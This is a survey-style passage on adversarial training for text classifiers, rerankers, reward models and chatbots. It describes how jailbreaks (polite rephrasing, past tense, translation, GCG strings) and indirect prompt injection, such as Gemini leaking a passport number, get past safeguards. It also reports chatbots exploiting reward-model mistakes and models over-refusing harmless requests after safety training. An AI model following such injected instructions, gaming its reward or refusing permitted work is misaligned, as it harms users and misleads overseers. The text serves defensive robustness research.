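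The attack has to run against the defended model itself. Raina and colleagues took texts that TextFooler had found against the undefended model and gave them to an overconfident model trained with a variant of PGD, which classified 52.5% of them correctly. When they ran TextFooler on a recalibrated copy of that model, accuracy fell to 18.4%. Using old attack texts can even change which defence looks better. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), fixed attacks and adaptive ones, which respond to the defence, gave opposite rankings of two defences on one of the models. Adaptive testing has overturned most of the claims for language model defences that it has examined. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin broke 12 defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had reported near-zero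 attack success. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed.

The search must also be allowed many queries, or a model may survive only because the attack stopped too soon. Counting the queries an attack uses doesn't replace this requirement. Researchers often treat a higher count as a sign of robustness, but an attack program also makes more attempts when it has lost the signal that guides its search. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, high-temperature training raised TextFooler's average from 101 queries to 180 on the film-review sentences, which fits either explanation.

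Finally, a test needs several kinds of attack, because a defence may disrupt one attack's search but not another's. The illusion of robustness was large under TextFooler but small under BAE, so anyone who had tested only with TextFooler would have had reason to doubt the result after trying BAE.

### Which earlier results pass

The exhaustive checks by Huang and colleagues and the certificates by Jia and colleagues avoid the problem because they don't rely on a search that could miss a successful attack, and they depend only on which class scores highest. These results are the best evidence that training can enlarge a decision region, though only for permitted changes.

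FreeLB++, the version of FreeLB with a longer search, passes part of the test. Li and colleagues ran three attacks, one of which adds misspellings, against each defended model. They allowed about 10,400 queries for an IMDB review of average length, and TextFooler used only about 1,026 on average against FreeLB++, so the limit was rarely what stopped the attack. But all three attacks are greedy. Li and colleagues also tried two attacks that search combinations of swaps, but left them out because they were slow and did poorly within the query limit. They report no recalibration for any defence, though they did advise against using votes to demonstrate robustness because of the related problem with SAFER's votes.

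Later results leave the advantage of FreeLB++ uncertain, even without recalibration. *MaskPure* (2024) and *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) both list FreeLB++ at 45.3% under TextFooler on IMDB, the same figure that Li and colleagues published. But *Adversarial Text Purification* took its figures from earlier work, so the agreement is not a replication. *GenFighter* (2024) reports that FreeLB++ performed much worse on AG News and SST-2, especially with RoBERTa, and leaves it out of the RoBERTa comparisons on those datasets. The reruns by Zhu, Gu and colleagues and by Formento and colleagues were also mixed. Some support for the method comes from ordinary FreeLB, which kept its gains on Rotten Tomatoes after recalibration.

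The evidence for MPAT is weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested it only with word-swap attacks, did not state the attacks' limits, and report no recalibration. They illustrate its strength with a news item about earthquakes in Japan. The PWWS attack fooled SAFER by changing 18.4% of the words. Against MPAT it changed 26.3%, turning "18 dead" into "18 bushed" and "Richter scale" into "Richter exfoliation", and still failed. A larger decision region would produce this result, but so would a search that no longer had a signal for choosing useful swaps.

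Nobody appears to have published a retest of FreeLB++ or MPAT with recalibrated confidence. A retest would take little more work than the original tests, since ordinary recalibration means fitting a single number before running the same attacks again.

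## Whether protection carries over to other kinds of attack

A defence that withstands a recalibrated word-swap attack may not protect against other attacks, such as scrambling letters, adding a sentence or writing something new. For instance, the embedding training by Yang and colleagues barely helped against MAYA, which rephrases whole sentences as well as swapping words.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested this more systematically by training copies of the same model on different kinds of change, then running the same attacks against every copy.

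### Models that score texts

Retrievers, rerankers and reward models give texts scores instead of labels. A retriever finds passages for a search query by comparing the query's embedding with each passage's. A reranker processes the query together with each of the retriever's top passages (100 in these tests) and puts the passages in a better order. A reward model scores a chatbot's replies, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot.

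It is easy to define a successful attack on models such as rerankers and reward models, whereas deciding whether a chatbot's reply is harmful takes judgement. A reranker has failed if it ranks an irrelevant passage first, and a reward model has failed if it scores a reply that people rejected above the one they chose.

This works less well after a hundred edits, because the edited text may have changed its subject. In one of Tamber and colleagues' examples, a reranker put a passage about trees first for a question about whether caffeine is a narcotic. After the 128 word swaps this took, the passage ended with a warning about coffee poisoning. It was still nonsense and didn't deserve first place, but some increase in its score was justified.

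### The attacks and the training

Three attacks edit an irrelevant passage or a rejected reply step by step:

- Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- Gradient-guided swaps replace words or pieces of words with the help of the model's gradient, as HotFlip does.
- Plausible swaps use words that a separate language model predicts for that position, much as BERT-Attack does.

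At each step, the program scores 256 edited versions and keeps the best 16, for at most 512 steps. A smaller search would have made the training look more protective than it was. With 128 steps and fewer versions per step, simple edits succeeded 72% of the time against an untrained retriever and only 9% against one trained heavily on such edits. With the full search, the figures were almost 100% and 78%.

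The other two attacks insert text. The first adds the search query to an irrelevant passage and succeeds if that passage then ranks first. The second adds an unrelated sentence, such as an advertisement, to a relevant passage or a chosen reply. It succeeds if the score rises at all, which is a much looser standard.

Tamber and colleagues compared five training methods. For simple edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences, the program makes one change to each training text $x$ and adds a penalty to the ordinary loss if the altered text $x'$ scores higher than the original:

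$$w\cdot\max\big(0,\;s(x')-s(x)\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the model's score and $w$ sets the strength of the training. If a change raises the score from 2.0 to 2.3, the penalty is $0.09w$. If it lowers the score, there is no penalty, so the model can still give a damaged text a lower score. Insertion training also penalises the model if an irrelevant passage with the query added scores higher than the relevant one.

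The fourth method is adversarial training on embeddings, using a single PGD step to find the perturbation. The fifth uses paraphrases written by a language model and penalises any difference between the scores of a text and its paraphrase.

### What carries over

The table shows results for rerankers at medium training strength. It gives the average number of steps for the three editing attacks and the success rate for insertions.

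| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence | Inserted query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% | 3.08% |
| Simple edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 3.05% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 2.96% |
| Embedding perturbations | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% | 3.29% |
| Insertions | 112 | 52 | 83 | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 114 | 55 | 88 | 21.1% | 2.57% |
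| Combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.32% | 0.03% |

A failed attack counts as 512 steps, so the averages understate how many edits the most robust models would take.

Training on one kind of edit also gave some protection against another. Training on simple edits more than doubled the number of simple edits an attack needed and raised the number of gradient-guided swaps needed by about 70%. Each training text contained only one edit, while the attacks made dozens or hundreds. This is more evidence against the strict reading of Zhang and colleagues' fourth premise, that training extends a decision region only near its examples.

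Embedding training carried over less well. It raised the number of simple edits by 38%, but the number of plausible swaps by only 4%.

Most attacks still succeeded after adversarial training. Simple edits succeeded 94% of the time against the untrained reranker and 76% of the time against the one trained on them. Retrievers were even more vulnerable, with gradient-guided swaps succeeding against every retriever every time. Training on such swaps raised the average number of edits needed only from 16 to 18.

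None of the training on edits or embeddings reliably protected models against inserted sentences. Insertion attacks on rerankers succeeded 21.1% of the time without adversarial training, 21.8% after training on gradient-guided swaps and 20.1% after embedding training. Training on simple edits at the weakest setting raised the success rate against rerankers to 28.9%. Against reward models, the rate rose from 2.3% without adversarial training to about 4% after embedding training at either the weakest or the strongest setting.

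A likely reason is that an inserted sentence leaves every original word in place. A model that has become less sensitive to changes in individual words has not learned to give a passage a lower score for containing an advertisement.

Insertion training teaches exactly this, and it cut the reranker's figure to 0.2%. The test used different sentences from the training, but it measured success by the same score rise that the training penalises, so it suited this method particularly well.

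The effect of insertion training on other attacks depended on the model. It slightly reduced the number of edits needed to fool rerankers. For reward models, it raised the number of gradient-guided swaps needed from 94 to 142, compared with 123 after embedding training. Tamber and colleagues don't explain the difference.

### Paraphrase training

Paraphrase training gave little protection. Afterward, attacks on rerankers needed slightly fewer simple edits and gradient-guided swaps, while attacks on reward models needed about a quarter to a third more edits.

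This fits the results for MPAT, in which synonym swaps helped more than paraphrases. But MPAT trains the model to give a paraphrase the correct label, whereas Tamber and colleagues only trained the model to bring two scores closer together. They also didn't test any attacks that use paraphrases. Their results are evidence against paraphrase training as a general defence, but don't show whether it would help against those attacks.

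Paraphrases may stay difficult to detect. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) reports on a competition to detect machine-written text altered by known attacks. The two winning teams detected 97.7% of these texts. But paraphrases (60.6% detected) and synonym swaps (61.3%) were among the hardest attacks to defend against, even though the teams had access to the code that generated them.

### Training on several kinds of change at once

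If each kind of training protects against only some attacks, it is natural to combine them. For each text, Tamber and colleagues' combined method randomly picks a simple edit, a gradient-guided swap or an insertion, and it also perturbs the embeddings. They left out paraphrases because these had helped little.

The combined rerankers and reward models were close to the best specialised model on almost every attack, and sometimes better. Ordinary performance hardly changed. The rerankers' average search-quality score rose from 61.5 to 62.4, and the reward models' accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%.

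Combined training cut the success rate of gradient-guided swaps against reward models from 95% to 65%, but cut that of plausible swaps only from 99% to 97%. Plausible swaps needed 83 edits on average instead of 49, though part of that increase comes from counting each failure as 512 edits. Without the failures, the averages would be about 70 and 45.

Tamber and colleagues also tested the reward models on a problem their training had not covered. A chatbot trained on a reward model's scores may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of writing better replies. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) with an ordinary reward model and another with a combined one. Another language model then compared the two chatbots' replies. It rated the reply from the chatbot trained with the combined reward model better in about 46% of cases and the other chatbot's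 better in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. The difference is small but statistically significant. The evidence for protection is indirect, because the comparison measured the quality of the replies, not how often either chatbot exploited its reward model.

Larger models were not consistently safer. In Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of strong reward models, inserted sentences raised the score 0.5% of the time for the version with 1 billion parameters and 2.0% of the time for the version with 8 billion. The 3-billion-parameter version was the most resistant of the three to edits.

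### Trade-offs between kinds of change

Making a model more robust to one kind of attack can make it less robust to another, and more training cannot always remove this trade-off. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved this for an artificial classification task in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*.

Each input has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, one strong number $x_0$ and $d$ weak numbers. The strong number equals $y$ with a high probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each weak number is $y\eta$ plus random noise with standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small. With $d=100$ and $\eta=0.2$, a single weak number predicts the label poorly, but the sign of their sum matches the label 97.7% of the time.

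One attacker can move every number by up to $2\eta$, which is 0.4 here. This is enough to reverse the average of every weak number, but not to turn the strong number from $-1$ into $+1$. Another attacker can move the numbers by 2 in total, which is enough to reverse the strong number but hardly affects the sum of the weak ones. A classifier that uses only the strong number withstands the first attack and fails under the second, and the opposite is true of a classifier that adds up the weak numbers.

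No classifier can withstand both. Positive inputs whose weak numbers have moved down by 0.4 look exactly like negative inputs whose strong number has been reversed. Any classifier that gets the one group right gets the other wrong, so

$$\tfrac12\,(R_\infty+R_1)\;\ge\;\tfrac12$$

where $R_\infty$ and $R_1$ are its error rates under the two attacks. Always giving the same answer would do just as well.

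The artificial task loosely resembles the situation with text, where adversarial training on embeddings prepares a model for small shifts spread over a whole text, while a word swap makes a large change in one place. In tests on real classifiers, such training has usually given at least some protection against word swaps, though it would give none if text behaved like the artificial task. The proof depends on the artificial data and on the sizes of the two attacks, and Tramèr and Boneh stress that such data are much simpler than real data.

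In their experiments on images, the trade-off was milder, usually lowering accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. On small photographs, two models, each trained against one kind of change, classified 71.0% and 66.2% correctly when attacked with that kind. A model trained on whichever change was worse for each picture classified 61.1% correctly when the attacker could choose either, compared with the 66.2% it could have reached without a trade-off.

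Training on both kinds of attack still worked much better than training on one. The model trained only on small changes to every pixel scored 16.4% when the attacker could choose between the two kinds.

An attacker can also combine different kinds of changes. On handwritten digits, a model trained on both pixel changes and rotations scored 83.8% when the attacker had to choose one of the two for each picture, but 62.6% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both. Tamber and colleagues ran each attack separately, so their results may overstate how well combined training would work against someone who inserts a sentence and then edits the rest.

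### Disguised words that people invented

People who post abuse write "stuppppid" or "repubLIEcans" because other people write that way, or because it gets past a filter. They don't usually run a program to search for such spellings.

Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Perturbations in the Wild* that most machine-made typos are not ones that people use. They had several attack programs disguise more than 3,000 offensive words, then searched for the resulting spellings in 34 million comments on online news. Only 7.1% of the spellings from TextBugger appeared there, and less than 0.3% of those from two other programs.

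Le and colleagues collected over 600,000 altered spellings from real posts by grouping words that sound or look alike. Their attack program, ANTHRO, replaces a text's most influential words with these spellings. People invented the spellings, but the program chooses which words to replace.

To test adversarial training, researchers collected human spellings from a separate set of comments and trained BERT classifiers on texts altered with them. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The mixed attack can use both the human spellings and TextBugger's machine-made changes.

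| Task | Human spellings, ordinary training | Human spellings, adversarial training | Mixed, ordinary training | Mixed, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 72 | 41 | 82 | 72 |
| Cyberbullying | 71 | 35 | 88 | 67 |

Training on human spellings roughly halved the success of attacks that use them, but much of that protection was lost against the mixed attack. Training on what people write therefore did not prepare the model well for what a program can invent. Protection carried over even less for a classifier that read only the sounds of words. On toxic comments, human spellings fooled it 14% of the time and the mixed attack fooled it 86% of the time.

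Some disguised text can be countered without adversarial training. VIPER, an attack that adds accents to letters, always fooled one model on toxic comments, but it succeeded only 9% of the time when a program removed the accents before classification. Altered spellings written by people were harder to undo. Adding a spell-checker to the filters for accents and lookalike characters lowered the success rate of these spellings by only 7.5 percentage points on average.

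Machine-made changes to characters can also remain a problem after training. In the competition to detect machine-written text, lookalike characters were the hardest attack (49.2%). In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) found that inserting vowel marks reduced some models' accuracy by 92%. Adversarial training made the models more robust overall but was least effective against changes to characters.

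### From machine-made edits to human ones

Ye, Le and Lee (2023), in *NoisyHate*, built a test set to measure whether detectors can recognize toxic comments that people have disguised in ways the detectors have not trained on. They inserted spellings from social media into toxic comments and had crowdworkers check that the results looked like something a person would write, which left 1,339 sentences.

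Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector from Jigsaw and Google, recognised 81.4% of the original sentences and 67.2% of the disguised ones. On the disguised sentences it did best of the detectors compared, followed by BERT with 55.7%. Yet Perspective had become much better at resisting older published attacks. One machine-made misspelling of "idiot" had once cut a comment's toxicity score from 0.84 to 0.20, but the same misspelled comment now scored 0.88. Fixing known machine-made examples had evidently not dealt with the disguises people use, though only four old examples support this comparison.

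More recent work has trained on machine-made edits and tested on this set. In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) altered comments in nine ways, including repeated letters, lookalike characters, masked letters, slang abbreviations and distracting words around the comment. A BERT detector trained on one kind of edit did well on that kind but often did no better than chance on others. Transfer between kinds of edit was much weaker than Tamber and colleagues found, perhaps because these nine kinds differ more from one another.

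Training on all nine kinds of attack together gave an average accuracy of 85.9%. Training on them one after another gave 78.3%, because the detector partly forgot the earlier kinds. ContiGuard, the method Kang and colleagues propose, also trains on them in sequence but reached 86.5%. It includes a few old examples in later training and uses a large language model to infer what each disguised text probably means. Without the language model, accuracy fell to 82.0%, so part of the protection comes from a model that could already interpret disguised text.

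Most of the detectors trained in sequence beat the earlier best of 67.2% on the human-written disguises in NoisyHate, and ContiGuard did better there than on the machine-made edits. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the human disguises being milder. Training on only 20% to 60% of the machine-made data improved the results on NoisyHate, presumably because a detector can adapt too closely to extreme edits.

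This is encouraging evidence that broad training on machine-made edits can help against human ones. But NoisyHate, as published, contains only toxic sentences, so a detector that labeled everything toxic would score 100%, and Kang and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate for this test. Both sets of comments also come from Jigsaw data, which makes the transfer easier than it would be on a new website.

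Similar training works in at least one other language. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) reports that training on disguised Korean abuse made detectors more robust to such text without harming their performance on ordinary text.

### Messages written to beat a classifier

People can also write an abusive message without disguising any words, and they may need less trial and error than a program. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, people were much more efficient than the attack programs at finding word swaps that fooled a sentiment classifier.

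Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a BERT classifier would label safe. The researchers then retrained the classifier on 1,000 messages that had fooled it, mixed with safe ones, and asked the workers to attack the new version.

Workers averaged 4.56 points against the original classifier, 2.56 against the first retrained version, and 1.6 against the second. In the later rounds, a message also had to fool the original classifier, but this made little difference because fewer than 1% of messages fooled the new version but not the original.

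For comparison, Dinan and colleagues collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier. The next table gives the F1 score for offensive messages, which is high only if the classifier catches most of them and raises few false alarms.

| Training messages | Test: round 1 | Test: round 2 | Test: round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 ordinary offensive messages | 68.6 | 31.8 | 13.7 |
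| Round 1 | 71.8 | 0 | 32.1 |
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 0 |
| Rounds 1 to 3 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 |

The zeros are by design, because each new round includes only messages that fooled the latest classifier. The first row shows that ordinary offensive messages prepared the classifier fairly well for the first round of attacks but poorly for the third. The workers had changed how they wrote. About 18% of the ordinary messages contained profanity, compared with 2.6% in the first round and 1.2% in the third. Workers turned to messages that no list of synonyms or typos would produce, using negation, figures of speech such as "snakes hiding in the grass", and remarks that only someone with the right background knowledge would find offensive.

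Adversarial training also made the classifier's warnings less reliable on ordinary Wikipedia comments. False alarms rose from 15% of warnings in the original version to 29% in the final one.

Workers tested the final version with replies in a conversation instead of another round of single messages. They saw part of a conversation and wrote an offensive reply to it. Their average score rose from 1.6 to 2.89, although the classifier had trained on all three rounds. "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless on its own but not as an answer to someone who asks whether to hurt themselves. A classifier that reads only the reply cannot distinguish the harmless use from the harmful one, however many replies it trains on. When Dinan and colleagues trained new classifiers on these replies, F1 was 59.0 for those that saw only the reply and 66.4 for those that also saw the conversation before it.

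## Adversarial training of large language models against harmful requests

Chatbots are open to the same kind of attack as abuse filters, because people can send them any message. Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making weapons, and some users look for prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway.

Training against jailbreaks requires a different definition of failure, because an attacker no longer has to keep the meaning of an original text. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) define failure as any harmful output, whether the prompt was a polite question or a string of nonsense.

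This avoids the dispute over what counts as a synonym, but someone has to decide which answers are harmful. Hu and colleagues had another language model score each answer from 0 to 1 and counted answers that scored above 0.5 as harmful. An attack could make many attempts at each harmful behaviour and succeeded if any attempt produced a harmful answer. A success rate of 40% therefore means that the attack worked for 40% of the behaviours, not that 40% of its prompts worked.

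### Continuous adversarial training

The most direct approach is to run a text attack during training. An earlier method, R2D2, did this with GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradient to find a string of characters to add to a request. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) report that R2D2 needed 2,570 passes through the network to produce each adversarial example. They perturbed the request's embeddings instead, which took 20 passes. One model update took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2. They call their method continuous adversarial training because embeddings, unlike text, can change by any amount.

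Each training example consists of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal, which was always "Sorry, I can't do that." The program looks up the request's embeddings $X$ and searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that makes the harmful answer most probable. The embedding of each word or word piece may move by up to 5% to 10% of the average length of the model's embeddings, depending on the model. After ten steps of searching, the program adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce

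$$\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid X+\delta)\;-\;\log p_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}}\mid X+\delta)$$

where $p_\theta(y\mid X+\delta)$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer $y$. The loss falls when the harmful answer becomes less probable or the refusal becomes more probable. Suppose that, under the perturbation, the model gives the harmful answer a probability of 20% and the refusal 10%. The loss is then $\log(0.2/0.1)=0.69$. If training changes these figures to 1% and 60%, the loss falls to $-4.09$.

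Standard adversarial training searches for any perturbation that raises the loss on the correct answer. With harmful requests, the search is for perturbations that make a particular wrong answer more likely, because a perturbation that made the model produce gibberish would also make the refusal less probable but would do no harm.

A model could minimise this loss by refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore also train the model on ordinary conversations, with no perturbation, and reward it for its usual answers. A variant of the method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations because it compares the model's probabilities with those it gave before training.

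### Whether the protection reaches text

It isn't obvious that training on perturbed embeddings should protect a model against attackers who can only enter text. Xhonneux and colleagues tested five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on 40 harmful requests. On Gemma and Zephyr, all three text attacks succeeded less often after this training. On Phi-3-mini and Mistral, one of the three, PAIR, still succeeded often. PAIR uses a second language model to keep rewording the request.

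PAIR succeeded against Zephyr 10% of the time after continuous adversarial training, compared with 40% against a closely related model trained with R2D2. Training on perturbed embeddings therefore did better than training on real text, as it had for classifiers with FreeLB++. The perturbations also seem essential, because Gemma became no more robust when Xhonneux and colleagues trained it with CAPO but without perturbations.

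Hu and colleagues later repeated the training on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and tested it on 100 harmful behaviours. Continuous training cut GCG's success rate from 39% to 4%, even though the training included none of GCG's strings, which are made of characters anyone could type. This is good evidence that embedding perturbations can stand in for text attacks.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between how well models withstand embedding attacks and how well they withstand GCG. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies they compared only about four models.

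Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a mathematical explanation. They study a version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, simplified so that all its steps are linear. The model receives worked examples of a numerical rule, followed by a new case to predict. An attacker may alter the last few examples, much as GCG adds characters to the end of a request. They prove an upper limit on the model's error under this attack, which falls as the radius of the embedding perturbations in training grows.

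This agrees with the finding that a larger radius helped classifiers. But a lower limit on the error doesn't guarantee a lower error, and a linear model that predicts numbers is very different from a chatbot that refuses requests.

The limit also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches its input in different directions. The limit is lowest when none of these values is very large or very small, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on their spread to continuous training. They report a better balance between robustness and usefulness in tests with six language models and six attacks.

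### Requests in a different style

Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models and the R2D2 model refused harmful requests phrased as commands, such as those that begin "Tell me", but often answered the same requests when they began "Could you please". Nearly all the harmful requests in the researchers' training data were commands. The R2D2 model also refused the harmless request "Tell me a story" but agreed to tell one when asked politely.

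Both errors suggest that the models had partly learned to refuse a style of sentence. A perturbation search around a command wouldn't correct this, because it only shifts the embeddings of the word pieces and keeps their number fixed. Adding "Could you please" lengthens the request, so the search can't produce the polite version at any radius.

### Two sources of error

Hu and colleagues base a general argument on failures of this kind. They mention two others, in which a model refuses a request but answers it when someone translates it into a less common language or rewrites it in the past tense.

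Hu and colleagues start from robust risk, which is the worst loss among variations close to each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Developers can calculate it only for a training set, not for every prompt people might send. Training can fail because the search for the worst variation of a training prompt misses it, or because the training set lacks whole kinds of prompt. Hu and colleagues say that research has concentrated on the search and neglected the training set.

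Zhang and colleagues made this same coverage argument about classifiers, but they blamed a search that stays too close to each training text. Hu and colleagues argue that training would fail even with a perfect search around each prompt, because there are too few prompts.

They divide jailbreaks into two types to match the two errors. Let $\tilde q(x)$ be the probability of the prompt $x$ among all the prompts that lead to harmful answers in natural language, and let $\tilde p_1(x)$ and $\tilde p_2(x)$ be the corresponding probabilities according to two language models.

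- A prompt is data-specific if $\tilde q(x)$ is high. Different models learn from much the same text, so Hu and colleagues expect $\tilde p_1(x)$ and $\tilde p_2(x)$ to be similar and the prompt to work on both models.
- A prompt is model-specific if $\tilde q(x)$ is low but $\tilde p_1(x)$ is high. It exploits a quirk of one model and usually fails on others.

A past-tense version of a request would be data-specific, while most of GCG's strings would be model-specific. To check this, Hu and colleagues collected attacks on Llama 3 and tried them on five other models. Natural-looking prompts transferred much more often than GCG's strings or randomly scrambled requests. The division is still a matter of degree. Xhonneux and colleagues note that some strings GCG produces on small open models also work on large commercial ones.

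### Distributional adversarial training

If the training set lacks whole kinds of prompt, the remedy is to find them. Hu and colleagues do this with a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, so they can answer a given prompt but can't easily produce a prompt for a given answer. A diffusion model can fill in a gap anywhere in a text, so it can start with a harmful answer and generate prompts that might have led to it.

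Distributional adversarial training uses prompts sampled from a diffusion model called LLaDA. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, the researchers sampled 1,000 prompts, tried them on the model they wanted to protect, and kept the 16 that worked best. They then ran continuous adversarial training on the resulting 1,600 prompts, with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations.

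Like MPAT, it perturbs the embeddings of newly created texts, but a sampled prompt only has to lead to the harmful answer and doesn't have to keep the meaning of an original text.

Hu and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Let $R_{\text{pop}}$ be the robust risk over the natural-language prompts that lead to harmful answers, and $R_{\text{diff}}$ the robust risk over prompts from the diffusion model. Then

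$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\;\le\;2M\varepsilon$$

Here the loss must lie between $-M$ and $M$. The symbol $\varepsilon$, which was a radius earlier, now measures how far the diffusion model's prompts differ from the real ones in total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of prompts.

If the real and sampled prompts for one harmful answer differ by $t$ in total variation, their average losses differ by at most $2Mt$. The average of $t$ over all harmful answers is at most $\varepsilon$, so the two risks differ by at most $2M\varepsilon$, which proves the result. For example, if $M=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, the risks differ by at most 0.2.

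The limit on the loss is a mild assumption, because a program can cut off extreme values. The assumption about $\varepsilon$ matters much more, because the theorem is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small, and nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ without knowing the true distribution of prompts. With $M=5$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the risks could differ by 10, which is the whole range of possible losses.

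Even a small $\varepsilon$ would leave two gaps. First, the theorem is about the average over all the diffusion model's prompts, while the training used 16 selected prompts per behaviour. Second, a low average risk allows for rare prompts that work every time, and a determined attacker needs only one of them.

### How well it works

Hu and colleagues tested each model with GCG, PAIR, random scrambling of the request, and the plain request repeated 1,000 times. Their hardest test used 1,024 natural-looking prompts from the diffusion model. The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3, in percent. The last column gives the share of requests that the model answered in XSTest, a test for exaggerated caution.

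| Training | GCG | PAIR | Scrambling | Sampled prompts | Any attack | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Continuous | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Continuous and GCG texts (MixAT) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Sampled prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Distributional | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

Continuous training stopped nearly all the scrambled requests and GCG strings, but sampled prompts still succeeded for 88% of behaviours. A small radius can't explain this failure, because Hu and colleagues set the radius to 10 million, which is no limit in practice. Only the number of steps restricted the search, as in FreeLB++.

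Training on sampled prompts without perturbing the embeddings had almost the opposite effect. It cut the success rate of sampled prompts to 23%, but scrambling still worked for 88% of behaviours. Each part of the method therefore protects against attacks that the other mostly misses. Using both reduced the chance that any attack would succeed to 36%. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the chance fell to 18%, compared with 93% after continuous training alone.

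When Hu and colleagues raised the number of sampled training prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of the sampled-prompt attack fell from 54% to 22%. The choice of prompts mattered even more than the number. When they trained a model on the 16 prompts per behaviour that had been least effective against the original model, the attack succeeded 61% of the time. Training on one effective prompt per behaviour worked better than training on 16 ineffective ones, presumably because a prompt that the model already refuses leaves little for training to correct.

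### How far to trust the gain

The same kind of generator produced the training prompts and the hardest test prompts. The harmful behaviours came from different collections, so the model had not simply memorised the test. But it may have learned to recognise the style of these generated prompts, and the large gain might shrink with prompts from another source.

On Llama 3, results for the other attacks show little sign of a wider benefit. Distributional training did slightly better than continuous training against PAIR (8% versus 13%) and slightly worse against GCG (8% versus 4%), but with 100 behaviours, both differences could easily be chance. Nearly all of the improvement from 88% to 36% therefore comes from the sampled prompts. Hu and colleagues tested five attacks, but did not test translation or the past tense, the two failures that motivated their argument.

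The results on Qwen2.5 are more encouraging. After continuous training, PAIR succeeded for 14% of behaviours and scrambling for 11%. After distributional training, these rates fell to 0% and 2%. Part of the improvement may come from a longer search during training, since distributional training took 40 steps for each perturbation and continuous training took 20.

The models also refused more requests. On XSTest, Llama 3's compliance fell from 66.0% to 46.4%. It fell to the same figure after continuous training alone, so sampling new prompts did not cause the drop. Compliance was even lower, around 40%, in the experiment with 1 to 16 prompts, which may explain why the best success rate there was 22% rather than the 32% in the table.

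A test of general knowledge would not have revealed this drawback. Llama 3 scored 63.8% on MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, before adversarial training and 63.9% afterwards. A chatbot that refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is obstinate in much the same sense as the classifiers that Chen, Ji and Evans describe.

Developers can change the balance by giving more weight to ordinary conversations during training. Hu and colleagues report that when they brought compliance close to its original level, their method still did as well as the earlier ones against sampled prompts. This is a low standard because the earlier methods failed for most behaviours.

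### Prompt injection and Gemini

These experiments used small open models. Developers of commercial systems have also published results from adversarial training, mostly against a related attack called prompt injection. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in something the model reads while working for the user, such as an email or a web page. The model should usually ignore the hidden instructions and finish the user's task, so refusing the task is also a failure.

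Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how the company trained Gemini 2.5. Its researchers generated varied conversations in which the model used tools such as email, and ran automated attacks to find hidden instructions that worked. To produce safe responses, they added a warning to the prompt and kept the answers in which the model did what the user wanted. They then trained Gemini on these examples with the warning removed, and also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes.

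They tested the new model by running the attacks again. The attacks were designed to make Gemini pass on a user's passport number while summarising an email or a calendar event. Training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table gives the percentage of test conversations in which each attack's best instructions worked.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
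|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search (random-looking strings) | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |
| Actor Critic (ordinary language) | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
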